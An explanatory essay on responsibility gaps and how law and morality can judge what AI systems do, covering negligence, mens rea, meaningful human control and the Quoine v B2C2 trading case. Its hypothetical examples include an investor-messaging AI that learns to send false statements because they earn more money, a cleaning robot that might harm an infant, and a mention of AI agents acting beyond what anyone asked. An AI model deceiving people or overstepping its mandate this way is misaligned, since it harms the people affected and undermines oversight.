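# Whether AI behaviour can be made intelligible within legal and moral frameworks

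## What law and morality need to know about an action

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now drive taxis and score defendants for sentencing judges. For more than two decades, lawyers and philosophers have argued over whether the behaviour of such machines can be understood within legal and moral frameworks. Anyone who judges conduct wants to know what someone did, why they did it, whether it was wrong and who must answer for it. Conduct is intelligible within a framework if people can use the framework to answer those four questions. People developed these frameworks to judge one another and later extended them to companies. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, leaves open whether they can also be extended to machines with some intelligence of their own.

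Making AI behaviour intelligible to law and morality is a different problem from the engineering problem of control, which means predicting, steering or stopping a system. For example, an operator may be able to switch off a machine even if nobody knows how to judge its behaviour, and a court can easily judge a driver whom nobody could have stopped.

### A scraped car, with and without a driver

A delivery driver backs her van out of a narrow street and scrapes a parked car. She was running late and reading the next address off her phone, and she reversed without looking. That was careless, so she must answer for it, and her employer will probably pay. The car's owner can learn most of this by asking her. She may lie or misremember, but they both know what sort of thing would count as an answer.

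Now suppose that a machine-learning system steers the van and scrapes the same car. Such a system's behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data, rather than from rules written out by a programmer. Its logs may record the van's path to the centimetre without showing what kind of act this was. The system may have failed to register the parked car, or it may have registered the car and scored a light contact as better than a long wait. If a person had been driving, the first would be an accident and the second close to deliberate damage. The Law Commission gives a more disturbing example, in which a domestic robot injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody can tell whether its software mistook the child for rubbish or calculated that the house would stay cleaner if the child were incapacitated. Without knowing the reason, it is hard to say what kind of wrong occurred, if any.

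Too many parties could be held responsible for the scraped car. One firm developed the underlying model, another may have prepared the training data, a third built the software into the van, and the delivery company put the van on the road. Each of them did something, probably months earlier and miles away, but none of them scraped the car.

### Control, knowledge and the demand for reasons

Philosophers traditionally set two conditions for moral responsibility, which Coeckelbergh takes from Aristotle in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2019). The control condition is that the action originated with the agent and nobody forced it. The knowledge condition is that the agent knew what she was doing. The driver meets both conditions. A brake failure that no inspection could have caught would excuse her because she lacked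 control, and a mirror that the garage had fitted wrongly might at least partly excuse her because she lacked knowledge.

Aristotle's list of the things a person can be ignorant of includes the instrument she is using. Coeckelbergh emphasises this item, which philosophers usually overlook. A judge who relies on a program's estimate that a prisoner will reoffend, without knowing how the program produced it, does not fully know what she is doing when she passes sentence. Learned systems therefore create ignorance in the people who might otherwise be responsible. If those people also lack control, it can seem that nobody meets the conditions for responsibility, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

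What people ought to know changes over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes a programmer who released an experimental "worm", a program that copies itself, in the early days of the internet. It spread far faster than the programmer had expected. People could reasonably ask then whether this was negligent, because hardly anyone had experience of worms, but today nobody would accept the programmer's failure to foresee the spread as an excuse.

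Someone who meets both conditions is answerable for the action, which means that others can properly ask for her reasons. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) write in *Unravelling responsibility for AI* that if an event was an exercise of a person's voluntary agency, it is reasonable to ask that person why she brought it about.

Coeckelbergh assumes that an AI system cannot itself answer for an action, because it lacks freedom and consciousness, and he openly sets aside whether this is a deep fact or a social convention. Porter and colleagues reach the same conclusion on different grounds, arguing that AI systems are not moral agents because they cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. Most people who write on the subject agree, but the argument is weaker than that agreement suggests. Philosophers have not settled which capacities make human beings free, and anyone who thinks that human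 choices also have sufficient causes will want to know which of these capacities the driver has and the van lacks.

### Four senses of "responsible"

Much confusion in this area comes from the word "responsible". Porter and colleagues adapt a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to distinguish four senses of it.

| Sense | What it takes | The human driver | The system steering the van |
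|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Being a cause of the event, though not necessarily the main one | Yes | Yes |
| Role | Having tasks or duties that come with a position | Must deliver parcels and drive with care | Has tasks, but no duties |
| Moral | Bringing the event about voluntarily, with its consequences reasonably foreseeable | Yes | No, on the majority view |
| Legal liability | Being open to punishment or to an order to compensate | Yes | No, because it is not a legal person |

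Porter and colleagues suggest a broad test for causes, under which a cause is a necessary element in a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. By that test, the owner who parked in the narrow street is also a cause of the scrape, though nobody would blame him. Causal responsibility is necessary for moral responsibility and for liability, but never sufficient for either. NHS England's guidance on patient safety incidents advises investigators to avoid the word "cause" altogether, since people hear blame in it. Porter and colleagues worry that such caution can hinder learning from accidents.

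A person can be morally responsible for an action without being to blame for it. A driver who swerves into a parked car to avoid hitting a child is responsible for the damage and can properly be asked to explain it, but she had a very good reason to swerve. She would be to blame only if she had also fallen short of a moral duty or of the care people expect from one another.

"The system was responsible for the scrape" is therefore true in the causal sense but, if Porter and colleagues are right, false in the moral and legal senses. To keep readers from confusing these senses, they mark a machine's outputs with an asterisk, as decisions* and actions*. The notation is awkward but justified, because the ordinary words carry many assumptions.

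### Fault, and liability without it

Most claims over accidental harm belong to tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs between private parties. Its main tool is negligence. By the account in the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), which describes American law, the person claiming must ordinarily prove four elements:

- **Duty.** Drivers owe reasonable care to other road users.
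- **Breach.** Reversing while reading a phone falls short of that care.
- **Injury.** The car has a dent.
- **Causation.** But for the driver's carelessness there would have been no dent, and a dent is the kind of result she could reasonably have foreseen. If the owner missed a job interview because his car was in the garage, that loss would probably be too remote.

Negligence is a form of fault, but strict liability does not require fault. If a delivery van's brakes were defective when the manufacturer sold it, a person injured as a result can recover damages from the manufacturer without proving that anyone there was careless. One justification is that businesses can usually bear or insure against such losses better than their customers can. Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong. A delivery company must pay for harm its driver carelessly causes on her round, though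 ordinarily not if she had borrowed the van to move a friend's sofa.

If software replaces the driver, the company can't be vicariously liable. Software is not a legal person, so it owes no duty and commits no tort for which the company could be held responsible. The car's owner has to show that the company, or someone further up the supply chain, was itself careless.

The Law Commission works through a negligence claim using its example of a domestic robot, supposing that the makers tested it exhaustively and followed every applicable standard. The injury would probably count as foreseeable even though nobody predicted it, because English courts do not require the exact mechanism of a harm to be foreseeable, and a robot moving around an infant might obviously hurt it somehow. The claim is weaker on breach. If the makers took all reasonable precautions, they were not negligent, and the family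 may have nobody to sue. The Law Commission also sees a difficulty with foreseeability as a test, because with AI "unexpected outcomes are expected". If that makes every harm foreseeable, the test no longer distinguishes one case from another.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group under one of England's most senior judges, concluded in a July 2026 legal statement that English law can largely deal with AI harms without a special liability regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that this is practical because in nearly every real case some person or organisation decided to deploy the system, and a court can examine that decision. He acknowledged that a reasonable deployment may still lead to harm, and that strict liability under the Consumer Protection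 Act does not extend to pure software. Causation may also be hard to prove, but he thought this problem more theoretical than real because courts have dealt with it in claims over mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos.

The taskforce is partly forecasting, because by its own account no court appears yet to have applied negligence to an AI failure. Still, its argument is strong on compensation. The Law Commission itself points out that many harms caused by humans leave nobody liable, so a gap needs fixing only if it defeats the purposes of liability. Under the taskforce's approach, the court judges the decision to put the van on the road rather than the scrape. That can settle who is answerable and whether the decision was wrong, but it doesn't make the van's own behaviour any easier to understand.

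### The guilty mind

Criminal law usually requires *mens rea*, a guilty mind, as well as a harmful act. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, divides this mental element into ranked levels.

- **Purpose:** causing the result is the person's conscious object. The driver rams the car because it belongs to a man she hates.
- **Knowledge:** she is aware that the result is practically certain. She only wants to get out, and can see that the van will not fit through without hitting the car.
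- **Recklessness:** she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. She knows that her rear window is iced over and reverses at speed anyway.
- **Negligence:** she should be aware of such a risk and is not. She reverses fast down a crowded street with her eyes on her phone, and it never crosses her mind that anything might be behind her.

Proof of a more culpable mental state always satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one. In criminal law, recklessness and negligence both require a gross departure from proper conduct, so a driver may have to pay damages in a civil court for a slip that is not a crime. Legislators have removed the mental element from some offences, mostly regulatory ones.

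Very little of the Model Penal Code's account of criminal conduct fits software. Under the Code, an "act" is a bodily movement, and a person is guilty only if her conduct includes a voluntary act or a failure to do something she was physically able to do. Reflexes and movements during sleep do not count as voluntary. The three highest levels of culpability (purpose, knowledge and recklessness) all refer to what the person is conscious or aware of. Some researchers have tried to define intention in terms that a machine could meet, but courts look for the guilty mind in a human being.

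The Law Commission gives the example of a company that lets an AI system write to investors by itself. The system learns through training to send false statements because they bring in more money. English law makes it an offence to induce investment by statements one knows to be false, or is reckless about. The relevant knowledge is the company's, which in practice means its people's, and none of them read the messages. They would be reckless only if they saw the risk of false statements and unreasonably took it. That may be hard to prove if the developers had tested the system well, so the company could profit from the false statements without anyone having lied.

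### Causes and reasons

The legal difficulty rests on a difference between two kinds of explanation. A causal explanation identifies what produced an outcome. In this case, the driver's eyes were on a screen, her foot was on the pedal, and the gap was forty centimetres too narrow. A reason explanation gives the considerations she acted on, which were that she was late and needed the address. Knowing the causes helps prevent another scrape, but the owner judges the driver by her reasons.

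Reasons in this sense need not be good, or even true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. Nothing justified the killing. Her supposed infidelity moved him to act, and the fact that he believed in it explains what he did. Donald Davidson argued that the reasons people act on are also causes, since a person can have two reasons for doing something and act on only one of them. But a cause inside the agent is not automatically a reason. Warren Quinn imagined someone with a brute disposition to turn on radios who sees nothing good about doing so. The disposition explains the behaviour, but the person still does not seem to act for a reason.

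Most current AI runs on trained neural networks, whose causal workings developers can examine in detail. A network consists of arithmetic on numbers that training has adjusted, so developers can record every step, change an input and run it again, which nobody can do with a human driver. Turning that record into an account a person can follow is much harder, and Coeckelbergh notes that developers often cannot say how a system reached its decision about a particular individual. Even a complete account of the mechanism would not solve Quinn's problem, because philosophers and engineers have no agreed way to establish which consideration a network acted for, or whether it acts for considerations at all.

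Coeckelbergh proposes starting from the people who ask for an explanation. Explainable AI is usually defended on the grounds that users need to know what they are doing. He adds that users owe an explanation to the people their decisions affect, whom he calls responsibility patients, such as an applicant refused credit by a bank or the families of passengers who died in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In ordinary life, people select what the other person wants and needs to know, and nobody expects a complete causal history. What makes an explanation good therefore depends on who is asking. The owner of the scraped car wants to know whether someone was careless and who will pay. An engineer trying to find out which sensor reading made the van go wrong may reach an accurate answer that is of no use to the owner.

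On this view the duty to explain stays with human beings, and a system only has to be transparent enough for them to fulfil it. That requires less than opening up the whole network, but a bank must still be able to tell an applicant why she was refused, and explaining why it bought its scoring software doesn't do that. Some systems, such as high-frequency trading programs, act too fast for anyone to ask why in time. Coeckelbergh thinks society should consider whether to allow that much automation in such cases at all.

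## The learning lift: the argument that nobody is responsible

The debate over responsibility gaps began with Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), a short paper about lifts, robot pets and a vehicle on Mars. Matthias argued that machines that keep learning after they leave the factory will cause harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible, and that society will use them anyway. Philosophers have since attacked nearly every step of his argument, but it is still worth studying because it makes responsibility for a machine depend on who controls it.

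### The lift and the robot pet

By 2004 manufacturers were selling lift systems that adapt to the traffic in a tall building. Matthias describes systems that use reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and adjusts itself according to the results. If a conference takes over one floor for a week, the system should learn to leave idle lifts waiting there, and when the conference ends it has to learn a new pattern. It can't learn these patterns without making errors.

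Matthias supposes that such a system leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer points out that the lift has changed its own settings since installation, so nobody at the company could have predicted or prevented this wait. A mathematician might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but that proof would not help the executive.

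Matthias bases his other case on AIBO, a robot dog that Sony began selling in 1999. Researchers had shown that it could learn new ways of walking, for example on deep carpet. Matthias imagines a more advanced version that keeps adjusting its gait. By trial and error it learns to gallop, which reduces friction with the floor and makes the battery last longer. It gallops around the apartment, runs into a small child and injures him. The manufacturer never programmed it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on.

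### The argument in six steps

Matthias's reasoning comes down to this:

1. A person is justly responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine passes this control to the operator through the operating manual, which specifies how the machine will behave in normal use. The operator is then responsible for what the machine does within the specification, and the maker for anything outside it.
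3. A machine that learns in use changes the rules by which it acts, so nobody can specify in advance what it will do in a particular situation.
4. Neither the maker nor the operator therefore has enough control over some of its actions to be responsible for them.
5. The machine cannot be responsible either.
6. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

It follows that people will suffer more and more harms for which nobody is responsible. Matthias assumes the fifth step because he is interested only in human responsibility.

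The manual in the second step can be common knowledge instead of a document. A candle comes without instructions, but everyone knows how to use one. According to Matthias, someone who burns down his house with a candle is fully responsible, even if he used it properly. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

Matthias accepts that some accidents have always lacked a responsible party. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost. He fears that learning machines will make such cases common enough to threaten both ordinary morality and the basis of legal liability.

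### What people can predict about a learning machine

Engineers working with researchers in medicine, law and philosophy have given the third step some support. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes a "semantic gap" between what designers intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. It traces the gap to three causes: the system is complex and unpredictable, so are its surroundings, and people hand over to it decisions that used to require human judgement. One example is a program that advises doctors on treating sepsis. Some of a patient's fluid losses never reach the electronic record, so the program may recommend more fluid for a patient who, as any doctor at the bedside could see, already has too much.

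Still, the third step is much more plausible for particular events than for kinds of event. Nobody could have predicted that this executive would wait for half an hour on this floor, but the manufacturer could predict that a lift which learns by trial and error will sometimes leave somebody waiting, since Matthias himself says that errors are unavoidable. He rejects this reply because a statistical fact, such as that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance, is no guarantee against error, so he thinks it cannot settle who is responsible for one. But people often hold each other responsible for harm that was predictable only in general. For example, they would blame a driver who reversed at speed with an iced-over rear window and hit a car, even though she had no idea which car she would hit.

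This also weakens the second step. A manual can state that the lift learns, that it will sometimes keep people waiting, and roughly how long. A building owner who installs the lift after reading that has accepted a known risk. In a footnote, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers. Many of his critics see this as the main point, but he calls it "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose.

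### Deploying the machine as an act

A person who deploys an unpredictable machine normally does so deliberately, and she controls that decision even if she does not control the machine. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who builds a highly autonomous vehicle on her own. She makes no effort to find or reduce the risks before sending it out, and afterwards she can't control it or predict precisely what it will do. It injures some bystanders. Hardly anyone would excuse her on the grounds that the vehicle was autonomous. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, say much the same of a military commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system that then kills civilians unlawfully. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reasons similarly about English law.

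Königs concludes that a responsibility gap can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious, and he challenges those who believe in the gap to describe a case. The case must involve conduct that is blameless because the machine is autonomous but would have been blameworthy with an ordinary machine. Such a case is hard to find, because blame normally depends on whether someone took proper care, whichever kind of machine they used.

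Matthias might answer with the example of the man who burned down his house while using a candle properly. The man did nothing careless, yet Matthias considers him fully responsible. So the two philosophers mean different things by "responsible". Königs calls a person responsible if others can justly blame or praise her, whereas Matthias thinks that controlling an ordinary device is enough to make its user responsible for what happens, and that a learning machine takes this control away. But few people would blame the man with the candle, and if he is not to blame, it is less clear that learning machines take away anything of moral importance.

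A better defence of the gap separates the decision to deploy a machine from what the machine then does. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, discusses an example adapted from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, in which a hospital's managers let a machine divide the budget among treatments and the result is bad. Di Nucci thinks the managers are as responsible as if they had divided the money themselves. Danaher disagrees, at least for some choices. Two parties can be entirely reasonable in taking a dispute to an arbitrator even if the ruling is unreasonable, and the purpose of having an arbitrator is to separate their decision from the ruling.

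The comparison helps Danaher less than he suggests, because an arbitrator can defend the ruling. Patients who lose their treatment can ask the managers why they used the machine, but nobody may be able to tell them why their treatment lost.

### Answering for bad luck

The argument's first step is that responsibility requires control. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener rejects this for one kind of responsibility, which he calls strict moral answerability. A person is answerable in this sense if she caused or contributed to a harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. She need not have been at fault or able to foresee what happened.

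Kiener's model is a case from Bernard Williams in which a lorry driver who has taken every reasonable precaution runs over a child. People would think the driver callous if he dismissed the death as nothing to do with him. Kiener believes the child's parents have a right to demand that the driver explain what happened, assure them that he took care and acknowledge his part in it.

Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason for doing something remains when someone fails to do it. A parent who has a reason to take her children to the beach today, and fails to, should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. Likewise, the driver's duty to guard against accidents leaves him with a duty to answer for the one he had. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what people expect of the driver, and admits that the argument is not conclusive. Some philosophers,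 including David Shoemaker, think people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, which would excuse the driver.

When AI causes harm, Kiener's condition covers many people. In one of his examples, Carol designs software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but the software occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan must both answer for it, and so must any testers, designers, regulators and consultants who contributed to it. Those who contributed less may have a less pressing duty to answer, but they still have one.

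So there are too many responsible people rather than too few. Nobody has the means to hold them all to account, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unfair. Kiener suggests that some of them could volunteer to take responsibility. In earlier work, *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, he asked whether people could take responsibility for harm simply by declaring that they do. The obvious objection is that a declaration alone does not make anyone responsible. He now answers that the volunteers were already answerable, and that coming forward makes it fair to single them out.

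*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) distinguishes a responsibility gap from a case in which many people are responsible. Its example of the second is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the designers had made mistakes. Several people were morally responsible, and the difficulty was working out who was responsible for what. In a true gap, investigators could learn everything about the accident and still find nobody responsible.

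Kiener's account fits the lorry driver better than the lift. Parents want to hear from the driver. It is less obvious that they would feel entitled to an answer from someone who tested one of the lorry's components years earlier, though Kiener insists that even a tiny contribution is enough. His account also gives victims less than they may want, because it does not require a detailed explanation. The robot pet's manufacturer could perhaps meet its duty by assuring the parents that it had done its best. They would then know who answers for the injury but might learn nothing about why the robot was galloping through their apartment.

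Kiener expects critics to say that blame is still missing. He replies that it is unclear why people would need blame once they have a fair system for answering to each other, and that they can still blame anyone an inquiry finds at fault.

### Whether a gap would matter

Some philosophers, including Daniel Tigard in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, deny that there is a responsibility gap. As Danaher summarises the argument, if someone behind the machine is a fitting target of blame, there is no gap, and if neither the machine nor anyone behind it is, the demand for someone to blame is mistaken. This addresses the wish for a culprit, but it does less for a victim who wants compensation or an explanation, which can be reasonable to want even if nobody is to blame.

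Königs allows that gaps may exist but doubts that they would do much harm. His position depends on how a gap is defined, and this part of the dispute is mostly about words. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer, who deny that gaps emerge, define one as a situation in which it is appropriate to hold somebody responsible but nobody qualifies. Königs writes that on that definition he would simply say there are none. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes as little sense as a calamity that bothers nobody.

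Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that if designers and operators can legitimately avoid blame, they have less reason to prevent harm. Königs replies that a responsibility gap never excuses careless or malicious people, so blame, compensation and punishment remain available as deterrents. That reply assumes others can tell who was careless. Burton and colleagues describe how hard it would be to prove that a manufacturer should have foreseen behaviour its product learned after the sale, and a manufacturer that knows this may take less care.

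Robert Sparrow raised a graver objection in 2007 about autonomous weapons. In passages that Königs quotes, Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, above all those of civilians. He says that an army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin".

Königs answers that the accepted rules of conduct in war require armies to attack only military targets, keep unintended harm in proportion and use the least harmful means available. An autonomous weapon can comply with these rules or break them whether or not anyone is responsible. He adds that what counts as respect depends partly on convention, and that a government could show it in other ways, such as putting up monuments to the people its weapons have killed. Monuments would not provide what Sparrow is asking for, because a family would still not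 know who decided to kill their son. Königs's stronger point is that the best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, that would be a strong reason to use them, but he does not claim to have shown that they would.

Danaher welcomes some responsibility gaps in tragic choices, where any decision sacrifices something of moral weight, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients. People who make these choices suffer for it and often face blame they do not deserve. A machine can make the choice without distress, but this relieves people only if they stop tracing responsibility back to someone. Danaher recognises that companies could abuse this, and gives the example of Facebook, which cited the complexity of its algorithms when it denied responsibility for antisemitic advertisements.

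Danaher restricts his argument to reliable systems that engage with the moral trade-offs, so it would not cover the robot pet, which gallops to save its battery without weighing anything against the child's safety. He also thinks it can be good for designers to leave unclear how a system balances competing claims. But he plays down the drawback that a patient who loses out then cannot find out whether the decision was wrong.

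### Four gaps, and a fifth for compensation

Many of these disagreements persist because the writers have different kinds of responsibility in mind. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four, and AI can create a gap in each.

- Culpability is blame for wrongdoing. Several firms and a driver may all contribute to an avoidable crash that none of them could individually have predicted or prevented.
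- Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons to other people. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic program may be unable to explain the diagnosis to her patient.
- Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain their actions to the public. Some American states used private contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and the contractors could not or would not disclose why it had gone wrong.
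- Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals in the first place. A manager may sincerely believe that her product's effect on people's privacy is not her concern.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci read Matthias as writing only about culpability. What Kiener calls answerability is closer to moral accountability, so Kiener could be right that many people must answer for the lift even if Matthias is right that nobody is to blame for it.

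Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also deny that learning machines created the problem, since large bureaucracies and companies have long done harm for which no individual was clearly to blame. But they don't think old remedies are enough. The philosophers Simpson and Müller compared AI to bridges, which occasionally collapse without anyone being at fault. Society accepts this as long as engineers have made the risk as low as is technically feasible and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that people broadly know what reasonable care means for a bridge but disagree about what it means for AI. They also object to letting engineers set the standard, and note that courts hearing medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on the profession's own opinion.

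Burton and colleagues also describe a liability gap, in which the victim bears the loss because neither the user nor the maker of a machine has to pay. Employers are vicariously liable for careless employees but not for machines, so companies have a financial reason to replace people with machines even where the machines are more dangerous. Claims against manufacturers do not close the gap. Under the UK's Consumer Protection Act, for example, a manufacturer has a defence if the defect arose after it supplied the product. Sony could try that defence for a gait the robot learned in the apartment, unless the learning program was defective. Burton and colleagues propose a statute that would make the user liable as if the machine were an employee.

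### Controlling a machine and answering for it

Under that proposal the delivery company would pay for the scraped car, but nobody would be better able to predict or steer the van. The term "responsibility gap" tends to hide this difference between paying for harm and being able to predict or prevent it. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept defective and proposes replacing it with two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". One can also separate the two problems by asking first whether anyone controls a thing, and then whether its behaviour is intelligible to law and morality.

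| | People can account for what it does | People cannot account for what it does |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody controls it | An ordinary lift, which goes where its passengers send it | A score that works exactly as specified, although nobody can give the reason for a particular result |
| Nobody controls it | A bull that breaks through a sound fence and tramples a neighbour's crops | An AI agent that does something nobody asked for, which nobody stops in time or can explain afterwards |

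A bull that strays into a field to eat the crops is out of control, but its behaviour is easy to understand. It can't do wrong, and English law makes its owner strictly liable for the damage. Some writers have proposed treating machines in a similar way, on the model of trained animals. The comparison works well for deciding who pays but less well for deciding what happened, because farmers have known for thousands of years how bulls behave, and nobody has that sort of experience with a robot that works out its own gait.

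The score has the opposite problem. A lender can test it, retrain it or switch it off, and it may predict very accurately who will repay, but an applicant who asks why she was refused gets no answer. Making the score more accurate would not give her one. An explanation does not give anyone more control either. A customer who learns why a company refused her a phone contract still cannot direct what its software does.

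The intrusion by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 may belong in the bottom right corner. An emergency stop could bring such an agent under control without making its behaviour any less puzzling.

The two problems are connected, however, because Matthias makes control a condition of responsibility. On his view, anyone who loses control of a machine is no longer responsible for it. The livestock rule shows that lawmakers can drop this condition for compensation. Few people would drop it for blame, or think that a farmer with a sound fence deserves to be punished when his animals escape.

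### Meaningful human control

Some philosophers have tried to define control so that whoever has it is also responsible. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci adopt a version that Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven in 2018. For an engineer, a person controls a machine if her behaviour has a reliable causal connection to the machine's. Meaningful human control adds two conditions, which apply to the whole system of machines, people and organisations.

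The *tracking* condition is that the arrangement responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts around it. The *tracing* condition is that, for each relevant action, at least one person involved in designing, developing or using the system knows what it can and cannot do. She must also know that others may properly hold her to account for its behaviour, and be able to fulfil that role.

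The galloping robot fails the tracking condition. Its gait responds to the state of its battery but not to the child's safety, which its makers and owners presumably care about far more. It might still meet the tracing condition if an engineer at the manufacturer understood this limitation and knew she would have to answer for it.

Constant supervision is not required. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think a driverless car could qualify without any supervision if it kept to a dedicated lane with signs it could read. They also think that being able to explain how the software turns inputs into outputs is neither necessary nor sufficient. Experts may be able to explain a system's behaviour after an accident that nobody could have foreseen, so an explanation is not enough. Nor is one needed, because the commander who knowingly deployed an unpredictable weapon is culpable even if nobody ever finds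 out why it fired on those particular people.

That last example also shows that meaningful human control can leave much unexplained. Such control makes someone answerable for the deaths, and she can explain why she deployed the weapon, but the families may never learn why it killed their relatives.

The conditions are still demanding, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci expect many autonomous systems to fail them. These include learning systems that can reprogram themselves without anyone being able to show that the changes follow human reasons. Matthias's lift may be one of these. He thought it unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines, but in an office building, going back to an ordinary lift would mean a somewhat longer wait.

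## Trading programs and an airline chatbot: attributing what software does to a company

A company cannot think or act by itself, so courts treat some of the acts, statements and knowledge of the people who work for it as the company's own, which lawyers call attribution. Companies now also make contracts and advise customers through software, often with nobody watching. Courts have attributed these contracts and this advice to the company without much difficulty. Knowledge is harder to attribute, because courts usually treat a company as knowing only what somebody in it knows, and it may be that nobody knew what the software was doing.

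### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market rate

The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran an exchange where people traded cryptocurrencies, including bitcoin and ether. It was also the exchange's main market maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other users had someone to trade with. A program set Quoine's prices based on current prices on other exchanges.

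On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update this program. The program could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. It sent no warning, because the alert was off. Over the next six days, other users' trades gradually used up the existing orders. By the night of 19 April so few were left that, by the platform's calculation, two customers who had borrowed ether from Quoine no longer had enough collateral. The platform automatically bought ether on their behalf, at the best price on offer, to repay the loans.

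The best price on offer came from the trading firm B2C2, whose program normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the platform. Maxime Boonen, the director who had designed almost all of the program, knew it would stop working if there were no orders to use, so he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, the two customers paid about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would normally have cost about 12 bitcoin. One of them had only 13.5 bitcoin in its account.

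Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in the exchange's conditions that made a filled order irreversible.

### What the programmer knew

Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until after they happened, but the court had no doubt that B2C2 had made them. It drew on an English case about insurers whose software issued policies automatically. Those policies bound the insurers before they knew about them, because they had chosen to do business that way.

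Quoine's main defence was mistake. In Singapore a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party actually knew it. If the other party merely ought to have known, a court may still set the contract aside under equity, a more flexible body of rules, but only if that party also behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on what the party who gained knew, and at midnight on 19 April nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades. In a commentary on the trial judgment, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik pointed out that on a literal reading anyone who traded by computer would be immune from the doctrine of mistake.

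Four of the five appeal judges, like the trial judge before them, avoided this result by asking what Boonen knew. His program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. The judges reasoned that such a program does what its programmer set it to do, so a court can infer the programmer's state of mind from its output. They asked whether Boonen knew, or ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. He did not need to have foreseen this particular mistake. The majority also took into account anything he learned between writing the program and the trades, so a trader who discovers a fault on an exchange and leaves his program running to profit from it can't plead ignorance.

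The evidence favoured Boonen. He had chosen the price mainly to keep his program running and to protect his firm in freak conditions. He had lowered it twice, thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at it, and knew nothing about Quoine's passwords. The trial judge had called the price opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority agreed. They also doubted that there had been a relevant mistake, because the customers had been wrong about how reliably the platform would work, not about the terms of the trades. The contracts stood, and Quoine had broken its own conditions by cancelling them.

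### Lord Mance's reasonable trader

The fifth judge, Lord Mance, formerly of the UK Supreme Court, emphasised an email containing the words "Major Quoine database breakdown", which B2C2 sent to Quoine at 6.15 on the morning after the trades. Boonen had realised what had happened as soon as he looked, as anyone who knew the market would have done. Lord Mance, who described computers as "outworkers, not overlords", proposed asking whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could have thought that the trades resulted from anything other than a fundamental error. If not, a court should be able to set them aside, provided that this does not harm innocent third parties who have since bought the currency.

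The judges disagreed about what people accept when they trade through computers. The majority thought both sides had accepted whatever their programs did within the limits set for them. Neither side had bargained for a right to review the trades afterwards, although they could have. Quoine wanted the court to imagine the traders meeting face to face, but the majority thought this would give them a final check they had chosen to do without. Lord Mance replied that the law of mistake exists for situations that people could have covered in their contracts but didn't.

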